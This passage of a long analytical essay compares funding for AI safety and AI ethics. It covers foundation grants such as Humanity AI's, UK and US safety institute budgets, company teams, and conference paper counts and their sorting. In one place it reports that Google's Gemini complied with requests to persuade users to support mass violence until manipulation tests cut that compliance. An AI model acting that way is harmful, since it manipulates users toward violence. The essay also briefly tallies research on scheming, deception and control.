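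The MacArthur Foundation listed five areas in the original announcement: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Education, culture and work make up three of the five, but the announcement doesn't give a budget for each area, so they won't necessarily receive three-fifths of the money.

The headings don't match AI ethics exactly either. MacArthur's examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending, which are standard subjects in AI ethics, although the word suggests AI safety. Work under "labour" could deal with a present harm, such as software that cheats employees of their wages, or it could help a firm and its staff use AI well, which isn't about harm.

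The pooled fund made its first grants, totaling $8 million, in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's copy of the coalition's release is titled *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, but that figure includes a $10 million call for proposals that had not yet opened. The Mellon Foundation (2026) published its copy on 12 May.

Ten organisations received $500,000 each. Six of them plainly do AI ethics or harms work:

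- The AI Now Institute studies accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government.
- The Center for Democracy and Technology lobbies for civil rights and civil liberties.
- The Center on Resilience & Digital Justice works on accountability and repair for digital harms.
- DAIR connects researchers with the communities that AI affects.
- TechEquity tries to hold the technology industry to account for its economic effects.
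- The Pulitzer Center trains and supports journalists who report on AI.

The other four are harder to classify. The Council on Foreign Relations received money for policy analysis, the Partnership on AI for bringing companies and civil society together, and Student Defense for guidance to colleges that adopt AI. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme that Data & Society leads. It will start with discussions in public libraries about how people want their communities to use AI.

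On a strict count, $3 million of the $8 million, or 38%, went to AI ethics and harms work. Including the Partnership on AI would raise the share to 44%, and adding AI Civics would raise it to 81%. The share depends largely on whether a public discussion in a library counts as a response to harm or as civic education.

Humanity AI (2026) opened its call for proposals on 10 September 2026 and limited it to education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture, which leaves out democracy and security. The *Open Call for Proposals* (Humanity AI, 2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million and excludes projects that consist only of research. A university group could not get money just to measure bias in a hiring tool, but a coalition of workers could get money to challenge AI surveillance in their workplace. The call therefore suits harms work much better than academic AI ethics.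 Applications closed on 21 October, so the $10 million is still only planned spending.

MacArthur has also announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the coalition. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each receive $2 million. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth each receive $1 million, while Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group each receive $500,000. MacArthur describes most of the grants as supporting work on policy, geopolitics, economics and public debate. Only AI Now and the Pulitzer Center clearly belong with harms work. They account for $3 million, and AI Now's $2 million is for its work on national security.

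The pooled grants and MacArthur's total $18 million, or 3.6% of the pledge. At an even pace, the coalition would have granted about $100 million by October 2026. The nine other foundations may well have made up much of the difference with their own grants, and five-year programmes often start slowly. But the $500 million does not yet measure what people working on present harms have received.

The pledge also cannot simply be added to the 2023 promise of more than $200 million, because a foundation that took part in both could count the same 2026 grant toward each.

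### Europe's small and precarious field

The sums are far smaller in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is roughly ten times that total.

The European AI & Society Fund is growing. Its *Our impact in 2024* records €3.5 million in new grants that year and support for 45 organisations and 14 fellows. Its *Annual report 2025* shows that it supported 60 organisations a year later and raised €10 million from 18 partners within 18 months. The fund's grants come from its partners' contributions, so adding the grants to the €10 million would count some of the money twice.

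The European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees in February 2023. Its report, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), called the groups working on AI "small and financially precarious". Two-thirds of the grantees also had money from at least one of the foundations that finance the fund. Grantees relied especially on three of these foundations, the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, for the general funding that pays rent and salaries. Several grantees were worried because some of those foundations were reviewing their strategies. Many said that without another grant they would have to cut back or stop their work on AI.

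The survey was voluntary, and the fund raises money for the field, so it has an interest in describing the field as short of money. Still, the dependence it describes is easy to believe, because AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving in a similar way. The two fields differ in the size of their budgets, and a group that already offers its staff short-term contracts has less to fall back on if one large donor leaves.

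In the same review, a programme manager at MacArthur said American funding was older and more substantial than European funding but had not grown steadily. A first wave came around 2017 and a second in 2020, when the racial justice movement led several foundations to fund work on biased AI. By 2023 hardly any new funders had joined, and interest in bias was already receding. Ford's and MacArthur's larger renewals that year fit that account, since neither foundation was new to the field.

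### How the ratio changes with the definition

People who complain that one field gets many times more money than the other can cite a wide range of ratios, all arithmetically correct.

| AI safety | AI ethics and harms work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2026: $1,852m | Humanity AI's first pooled grants: $8m | 232 to 1 |
| Plans for 2026: $1,852m | One year of Humanity AI's pledge: $100m | 19 to 1 |
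| Coefficient Giving's listed grants for 2026: $287m | Humanity AI's pooled grants and MacArthur's $10m: $18m | 16 to 1 |
| Giving in 2025: $566m | One year of the pledge, for democracy and security only: $40m | 14 to 1 |
| Giving in 2025: $566m | One year of the pledge: $100m | 6 to 1 |
| Giving in 2025: $566m | One year of the pledge, plus the People-First AI Fund: $150m | 4 to 1 |

The ratio of 232 to 1 is worthless because it compares what thirteen funders hoped to give in a whole year with one coalition's first instalment. The ratio of 16 to 1 at least compares awarded grants on both sides, but it omits Coefficient Giving's unlisted grants, every other AI safety funder, and whatever Ford, Omidyar and the rest gave on their own.

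The ratio of 14 to 1 leaves out education, culture and labour and assumes that Humanity AI will divide its money equally among its five areas. That is too strict, since some work on labour concerns present harms. The ratio of 4 to 1 is too generous. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports grants of $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later. Its *Committing to communities* promises $50 million more in 2026 for non-profits "engaging with AI to advance their missions". That description covers a food bank that uses a chatbot to answer its email, even if the food bank does no research on discrimination and doesn't hold any company to account.

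Funding totals for AI safety also depend on how it is defined. Macroscopic's AI programme includes the welfare of AI systems, which is not about preventing a catastrophe for people. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants, with dated grants going back to 2007. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong, and that the totals for funders who don't report their giving are guesses.

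Counting work that serves both fields, such as auditing and interpretability research, toward both totals could change the ratio more than any of these choices. Nobody has identified which grants pay for such work, but suppose a quarter of the $566 million in 2025 paid for work that also helps with present harms. Counting that quarter on both sides would raise the $100 million for AI ethics and harms work to about $241 million and cut the ratio from 6 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1. People who think the fields overlap heavily will see a smaller imbalance in the same figures. An ethics researcher might object that an interpretability grant to a safety laboratory has never helped a rejected loan applicant, and would then keep the ratio at 6 to 1.

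The money for AI ethics and harms work is also harder to find. In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund found that few foundations used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes. Most described what they did as work on democracy or human rights. If such a foundation gives a civil liberties group general funding, and the group spends part of it suing a police force over face recognition, no list of AI grants will include that part. AI safety has fewer hidden grants of this kind, because its donors usually name the risk they want to reduce.

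However, hidden grants would have to be very large to close the gap. To match AI safety's $566 million in 2025, foundations would have had to spend more on AI ethics and harms work in that one year than Humanity AI has promised over five. That seems unlikely, given that the field's own funders in Europe describe it as precarious. Private donors therefore give several times as much to AI safety as to AI ethics, and an argument that AI safety receives too little can only rest on its stakes or on what more money would achieve.

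### Donors who give across the line

The two groups of donors are not entirely separate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exists mainly to reduce existential risk, but it named one of the three tracks in its 2026 round Fairness. That track received $8.02 million, almost exactly what Humanity AI awarded in its first pooled grants. The name is weak evidence of what the money pays for. If most of it went to work on discrimination or unaccountable decisions, the fund gave that work about as much in one round as Humanity AI, the largest coalition of ethics donors, had given through its pool. If "fairness" meant something else, such as how nations or companies share the benefits of advanced AI, little of the money went to that work.

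Tallinn's stated priorities also include liability laws for AI and requirements to label it. People who work on present harms have asked for both, though perhaps for different reasons. The investor Jan Beckers launched the new German fund with the €50 million pledge in September 2026. The fund lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

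Money has also moved in the other direction. The Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's founding partners, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries to reduce risks from AI. The foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists the second grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so anyone sorting grants by programme name would count it as AI ethics.

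These grants, $450,000 from Packard and at most $8 million from the Fairness Track, are small compared with the totals. They show that donors sometimes fund work outside their main interest, but they do not suggest that either side will soon fund much of the other's work.

### Anthropic's listing and money still in shares

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could bring far larger sums into philanthropy, but it has not yet produced a grant to either field. The company's founders have pledged to give money away, but they can revoke those pledges. Founders and employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before selling their shares. Laboratories and legal groups will have none of this money to spend until they sell their shares or donate them to a charity.

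The Public Benefit Fund's first grant concerns workers, so its subject is closer to Humanity AI's work on labour than to research on catastrophic risk. It would count as AI ethics only if it addressed harm that AI systems do to workers, rather than how people adapt to changes in the job market.

The value of a pledge in shares also moves with the market. If a founder pledges half of a $1 billion stake and the price falls by 40% before the sale, the pledge shrinks from $500 million to $300 million. The founder also still has to choose causes, which may be unrelated to AI. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their AI policy funding could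 affect. According to Manifund, the charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

Some AI safety funders would not accept money from Anthropic's staff. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

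## What governments and AI companies spend

Government budgets are public, but many cover both AI safety and AI ethics, or include either field as a small part of something broader. AI companies employ many of the researchers in both fields but publish little about what they spend on either.

The table gives the main public budgets as of November 2026.

| Body or programme | Money or staff | Status | What it covers |
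|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m a year to 2029/30 | Planned (October 2025) | AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120m, no stated period | Announced (October 2026) | AI safety |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Over £27m in total | Pooled fund with private backers | AI safety |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m for 2026 | Appropriated | AI safety, national security and industry |
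| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $28m for 2027 | Requested | The same |
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff | In post (August 2026) | Both fields |
| UK Research and Innovation, AI funding | £1.6bn over four years | Committed | Mostly AI development |

### The institutes that test advanced models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. The science and technology ministry put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With rising prices, the plan implied a slow decline in real terms.

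In October 2026 the government added £120 million to AISI's budget but did not specify over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If all of it falls within the four planned years, AISI's average budget rises from £60 million to £90 million a year.

In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the industry association techUK counts that money as part of at least £415 million for AI security. Much of the rest is only loosely related to AI safety. The government is putting £165 million into countering biological threats, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect them, and £130 million into cyber defence. Both could help prevent a catastrophe, but governments had reasons to prepare for epidemics and hackers before advanced AI existed. A £40 million unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, described in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026),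 is much closer to AI safety. None of the sums in the Treasury's announcement is specifically for work on discrimination or privacy, although £23 million over three years will go to an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards.

AISI's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million for research. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the project's backers, along with philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, but there is no public breakdown of what each contributed. Adding the whole fund to AISI's budget would therefore count some private money as public spending.

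The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. Congress gave it $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* estimates that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which fits the official British figure of £60 million (roughly $80 million). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the funding gap lower, at almost six to one, and says AISI has more than three times the staff.

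The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Gates and Szakal, who presented the request in June 2026, work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Their starting figure is slightly higher than the one most people cite. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Some of CAISI's increase would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, but the plan also includes promoting American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models, so the budget is not purely for AI safety.

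Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed larger sums. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced his bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill provided for $20 million a year, though Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. In November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before Democrats take control of the House in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

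A bill like this only authorises spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, and the government was running on a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December. Until Congress settles the budget, both the $28 million and the $100 million are proposals.

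CAISI also has problems that money alone would not fix. It has no permanent director, and developers do not have to follow its advice. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. If that continues, the public will not see the results of the tests that a larger budget would pay for.

The EU AI Office is easier to measure in staff than in money. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. It then had about 145 employees, perhaps 35 of whom supervised the most capable models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. A researcher cited there thought the job would probably take more than 150 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a number close to 35 for the evaluation unit.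 The office is adding 38 people, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

Its duties include loss of control and chemical and biological weapons, but also deepfakes and threats to fundamental rights, so its staff cannot all be counted under either safety or ethics. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology has warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay makes a narrow focus on cyberattacks and loss of control more likely,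 because high-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, both central concerns of AI ethics.

Public budgets also understate the resources available to these bodies, because donors pay for some of the expertise they need. In the first half of 2026, the charity Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The AI Office needs such tests to enforce its rules, according to the charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

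### Public research on fairness and responsible AI

Public research funders could give AI ethics as much as the institutes give AI safety. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030. SME Web's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion* lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priorities. An equal split would give that priority about £67 million a year, slightly more than AISI's planned budget. But UKRI has not promised an equal split, and trustworthy AI could include safety research as well as work on fairness.

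In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised $10 million in 2019 for a three-year programme on fairness in AI. That is about $6.7 million a year, or two-thirds of CAISI's budget in 2026. Half came from a company that sells AI, so this money too was only partly public.

Research on bias then became politically risky. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it was cancelling grants that did not fit its priorities, such as those on misinformation or on diversity, equity and inclusion. Studies of biased AI could easily fall into those categories, but the categories alone do not show how much AI fairness research the NSF cancelled.

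The agency's total budget is a poor guide to that loss, because fairness research could lose most of its grants without changing the total much. For 2026 the administration wanted to cut the budget by 57%, but congressional negotiators settled on a cut of about 3%, from $9.1 billion to $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. For 2027 the administration has proposed cutting the combined budget of NASA, the NSF and the White House science office by 31.3% (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations*), though Congress may reject that too.

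Research that uses AI is doing much better. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government pledged the money in July 2026, although its senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. A university can therefore gain funding for research that uses AI while its researchers who study bias in AI lose theirs.

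AI ethics has lost attention as well as money. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) describes the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began setting up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The plans included a working group on society and technology. Oduro, who works at Data & Society and co-wrote *Whose Safety?*, asked for bias and discrimination to be part of every group's work. Instead, the society and technology group became one on safety and security. Oduro is an advocate for one side, but she attended the meeting, and her example is more direct evidence of one field displacing the other than most of the evidence on how lawmakers spend their time.

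### Why a regulator's budget fits neither field

Some of the largest public budgets that could help with present harms belong to regulators that existed long before modern AI. Privacy authorities investigate misuse of personal data, consumer agencies pursue deceptive products, and equality bodies handle discrimination at work. Congress gave the US equality body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), $455 million for 2024, more than 45 times CAISI's budget.

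Very little of that is spent on AI. Suppose an EEOC investigator receives 100 complaints in a year, two of them about employers that used software to reject applicants. The investigator's salary pays for work on all 100, and nobody may know that software was involved until the investigation is well under way. We therefore can't tell from the EEOC's total budget how much goes to such cases. If the share were 1%, it would be about $4.6 million, less than half of CAISI's budget. If it were 10%, it would be more than four times CAISI's budget.

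The claim that present harms are well resourced depends heavily on which regulators people count. If they count the whole EEOC and every privacy and consumer agency, governments spend far more on present harms than on AI safety. But these agencies also handle unfair managers, false advertising and stolen customer records, and more AI cases may leave them less time for the rest.

If an anti-discrimination agency counts toward AI ethics because it could take an AI case, then a cyber-defence centre or an epidemic laboratory should count toward AI safety because it could respond to an AI-assisted attack. The British government's extra £295 million for cyber defence and biological threats would then belong in the AI safety total. Counting only money set aside for AI avoids inflating the totals, but it leaves out real legal protection. Many public agencies can deal with AI's present harms, but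 governments set aside little money specifically for this work.

The administration's 2027 request would cut a group of agencies that includes the EEOC by 40.2%, to $725 million, according to James. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists the trade representative and the Legal Services Corporation in that group, so the EEOC's own cut could be much larger or smaller than 40%.

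### What happened to the companies' teams

Both fields have lost well-known teams inside technology companies. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven near the end. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members into work on generative AI.

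When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20%.

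Closing a team does not always reduce the work being done. If Meta's fairness researchers moved into product groups, they may have been able to correct a model before its release instead of criticising it afterwards. But their new managers also had products to launch, and a researcher who reports to the head of a product has little power to delay it. Outsiders can see that a team has closed, but they usually can't tell whether its former members still do the same work.

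In 2026 it is still hard to tell how much companies spend on safety and ethics. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft report billions in research spending without listing either separately. Developers publish safety test results in documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable include vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer. These documents show what the tests found, but not how many people the company employs to fix such problems or what share of its computing power those people use.

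Companies have made some outside contributions public. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, will support Britain's new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may cost the companies less than their face value, because serving one more customer can cost less than the price charged. They also help scientists use AI against biological threats, which is different from making the companies' own models safe.

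Signing a code of practice does not commit a company to a safety budget. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not, and X has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can use the code to show that they obey the law, but each can decide how many people it needs for that.

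### Safety work that helps sell the product

Even an auditor with full access to the accounts would have to decide which spending counts as safety or ethics. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell, so a company that cared only about revenue would still pay people to correct it. Much of that work uses the same methods that safety researchers use to make models follow human intentions. Bias testing is similarly hard to classify as ethics spending, because it helps sell recruitment software to employers who fear discrimination lawsuits.

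A company might have 100 people in its safety division, of whom 60 stop the chatbot from giving offensive or illegal answers, 25 protect the company's computers from thieves, and 15 study whether models conceal their goals. The company could truthfully report 100 safety staff even though only 15 work on a danger its customers would not notice.

One way to decide is to ask whether the work reduces harm, whatever the company's motive. All 100 people might then count. An example from Google supports this approach, because work that spared the company embarrassment also made its model safer. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would comply with requests to persuade users to support mass violence. After FAR.AI told the company, Google developed its own tests for manipulation, and the model's compliance with such requests fell by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge.

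A donor deciding whether a problem is neglected should ask whether companies would do the work without a grant or a law. Companies have good commercial reasons to employ the 60 people who correct offensive answers, so a donor adds little by paying for more of them. They have less reason to employ the 15 who study concealed goals, especially if their findings might delay a launch. Work that helps sales belongs in the total when measuring protection, but most of it should be left out when judging neglect, along with most of the bias testing that customers already demand.

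### The comparison with AI development

Spending on AI safety and AI ethics is tiny next to spending on AI itself. After their first-quarter 2026 results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and computer chips. That was up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

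The four companies planned to spend about $390 for each dollar of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expected donors to give to AI safety in 2026, and $7,250 for each dollar of one year's share of Humanity AI's pledge. They planned to spend about 9,000 times AISI's basic budget and 72,500 times CAISI's. Someone who worries about either field can fairly say that the institutions meant to examine AI are tiny compared with the industry that builds it. The difference in funding between the two fields also looks much less important when compared with the companies' spending.

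However, the comparison is weak evidence of how much more money either field needs. A data centre costs billions because it contains enormous numbers of chips, whereas an auditor may need only a salary and access to the model. The $725 billion also includes spending unrelated to advanced AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out most researchers' wages and the four companies' own spending on safety and ethics. Both fields probably need more money as AI spending grows, but not necessarily a fixed share of it.

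It is also unclear whether AI safety funding is gaining on spending on AI development. In 2025 the four companies spent about $724 for every dollar that Manifund's thirteen funders gave to AI safety. Based on plans for 2026, that ratio nearly halved, but based on the roughly $606 million in grants recorded by November, an incomplete count, it rose to about 1,200 to 1. The actual change depends on how much of the planned money turns into grants.

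### A fixed share for safety

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Safety budgets would then grow automatically as companies spent more on AI, and if every company had to follow the same rule, none would fall behind its rivals by spending on safety.

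The proposed third applies to research and development rather than buildings, so it would come to much less than a third of the $725 billion of capital spending. A third of that capital spending would be about $242 billion a year, roughly 130 times what Manifund expected all its AI safety funders to give in 2026, and more than such a small field could spend sensibly. A company could further reduce the amount it had to spend by classifying some of its research as product engineering.

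Companies could also meet the target by relabeling existing work. A developer with a research budget of $9 billion that spends $1 billion on safety would have to find another $2 billion. It could move researchers onto neglected problems, or it could rename $2 billion of its current work on security, offensive answers and following instructions. The rule would need a public definition of what counts as safety or ethical use and an outside auditor with access to the accounts, and writing that definition would reopen the dispute between the two fields. Because the proposal covers both safety and ethical use, a company could satisfy it while spending almost nothing on one of them.

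OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power is the closest thing to a real test of a company's safety commitment. The promise applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to later additions. If the company's total supply had grown tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total. Outsiders could not check whether the team was getting even that much, and they learned of the reported shortfall only after the team's leaders had left.

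A small levy on developers, paid to independent bodies, would be easier to check than a large share that companies spend on themselves. A levy of 0.1% of the $725 billion would raise $725 million a year, more than 70 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Governments could divide the money between testing advanced models and investigating discrimination, and the public could see how they divided it. Governments would still have to find staff, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. Part of any new budget would therefore go toward competing for staff with the companies they are supposed to examine.

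## Researchers and papers on each side

Funding is a poor guide to how much research each field publishes. Private donors gave AI safety several times as much as AI ethics in 2025, but the leading AI conferences accepted only slightly more papers on safety (1,282) than on ethics (1,213) that year. In 2020, they accepted 34 papers on safety and 318 on ethics.

These figures come from *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), in which Silva uses published research to test her argument about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. She collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Seven mainstream conferences on machine learning or language technology supplied 97.5% of the papers. The other three, FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, specialise in ethics.

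A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability and explanation of more ordinary systems, and everything else. It kept doubtful cases, which left 8,374 candidates for the two fields. A related model then removed papers that treated ethics or safety as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers over the six years.

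AI safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with most of the rise coming after 2023, when its share was still 1.5%. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, but the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled as the conferences nearly tripled in size. AI ethics therefore did not shrink as AI safety grew, though nobody knows how many ethics papers would have appeared if AI safety had not grown.

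AI ethics papers are also more spread out across conferences than safety papers. About two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the mainstream conferences, compared with about 97% of safety papers. The three ethics conferences accepted only 63 safety papers in six years. In 2025 the mainstream conferences accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, a ratio of about three to two.

### How reliable the sorting is

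Silva checked the sorting by giving samples of the papers to a second language model. The two models gave the same answer for 98% of papers on whether to keep them in the first round, and for 85% on whether the concern was central enough to count. The 85% is weaker evidence than it sounds because most candidates pass that test, so two careless readers who nearly always said yes would also agree most of the time.

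Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree, corrected for chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first-round decision but only 0.46 for the decision about centrality.

One of the paper's two authors then reviewed the disagreements and gave 131 verdicts, 96 of which matched the original label. The author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes about centrality, but in only 12 of 30 disputes about the first round. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped, an error the later check is supposed to catch. Nobody reviewed the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they share remain in the data.

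Errors like these could easily account for AI safety's lead of 69 papers over AI ethics, but not for the rise in safety papers from 34 to 1,282.

### What counts as a safety paper

The lead also depends on how AI safety is defined. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as AI safety. Interpretability research on toy models also counts if it gives general insight into how models work. Silva includes attacks on language models too, but classifies attacks on simple image classifiers as reliability research.

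The table shows how the 2025 totals change under other choices. The figures marked "about" are based on the shares Silva reports for interpretability (32.5% of safety papers that year, including a few on monitoring) and privacy (about 22% of ethics papers).

| Papers counted, 2025 | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| All ten conferences | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Mainstream conferences only | 1,255 | 836 |
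| All ten, without interpretability | about 865 | 1,213 |
| All ten, without privacy | 1,282 | about 950 |
| All ten, without either | about 865 | about 950 |

Interpretability serves both fields, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the comparison. Without it, AI ethics is clearly ahead. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other work on resisting attacks made up another quarter of safety papers over the six years. If that share was the same in 2025, leaving out those papers too would reduce AI safety to about 540 papers.

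But the ethics total has a similar problem. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, are about privacy, and much of that is technical work on keeping training data secret. Silva's rules classify methods that protect such data as ethics and attacks that extract it from large language models as safety, so work on the same privacy problem can count toward either field.

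Very few of the safety papers deal directly with the catastrophes that donors worry about. In six years of papers, Silva found 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous abilities, two on control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has bad goals) and one on biological risk. Those 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety total. This count is too strict a measure of the whole field, since many interpretability researchers also want to detect scheming. Still, the rapid growth in safety papers is not evidence that researchers are doing enough work on catastrophes.

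Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, accounted for about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over the same period as research on chatbots grew.

### Harm to people, and race

Silva also recorded whether an abstract mentions harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. About 11% of safety abstracts do, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Her rules explain part of the gap, because they exclude abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content". Even so, the low share of safety abstracts shows that safety researchers rarely connect their work to people whom AI is hurting now. That share barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in the first three years to 11.3% in the last three.

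About 1% of AI safety papers use data from human participants, compared with about 10% of AI ethics papers, and 0.4% use audits, compared with about 5%. Even in AI ethics, most papers rely on automated measurements.

Race is a rare topic in both fields. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention it, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Under Silva's definitions, most work on racial bias counts as ethics, so she also used measures that do not depend on those labels. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only three of the papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

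Papers on race made up 5–7% of AI ethics papers every year. Only 77 papers in six years named Black or African-diaspora communities, though this is a minimum because the model missed some abstracts that only implied them. More money for AI ethics in general would not necessarily raise the share of papers on race, which did not grow even as the field's output nearly quadrupled.

### Who writes with whom

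Few researchers write papers with colleagues from the other field. Roytburg and Miller measured this in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, most of which are also in Silva's study. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main subject was something else. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the search alone produced false matches at rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

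They gave each paper a score by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They classed papers that scored 1 as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

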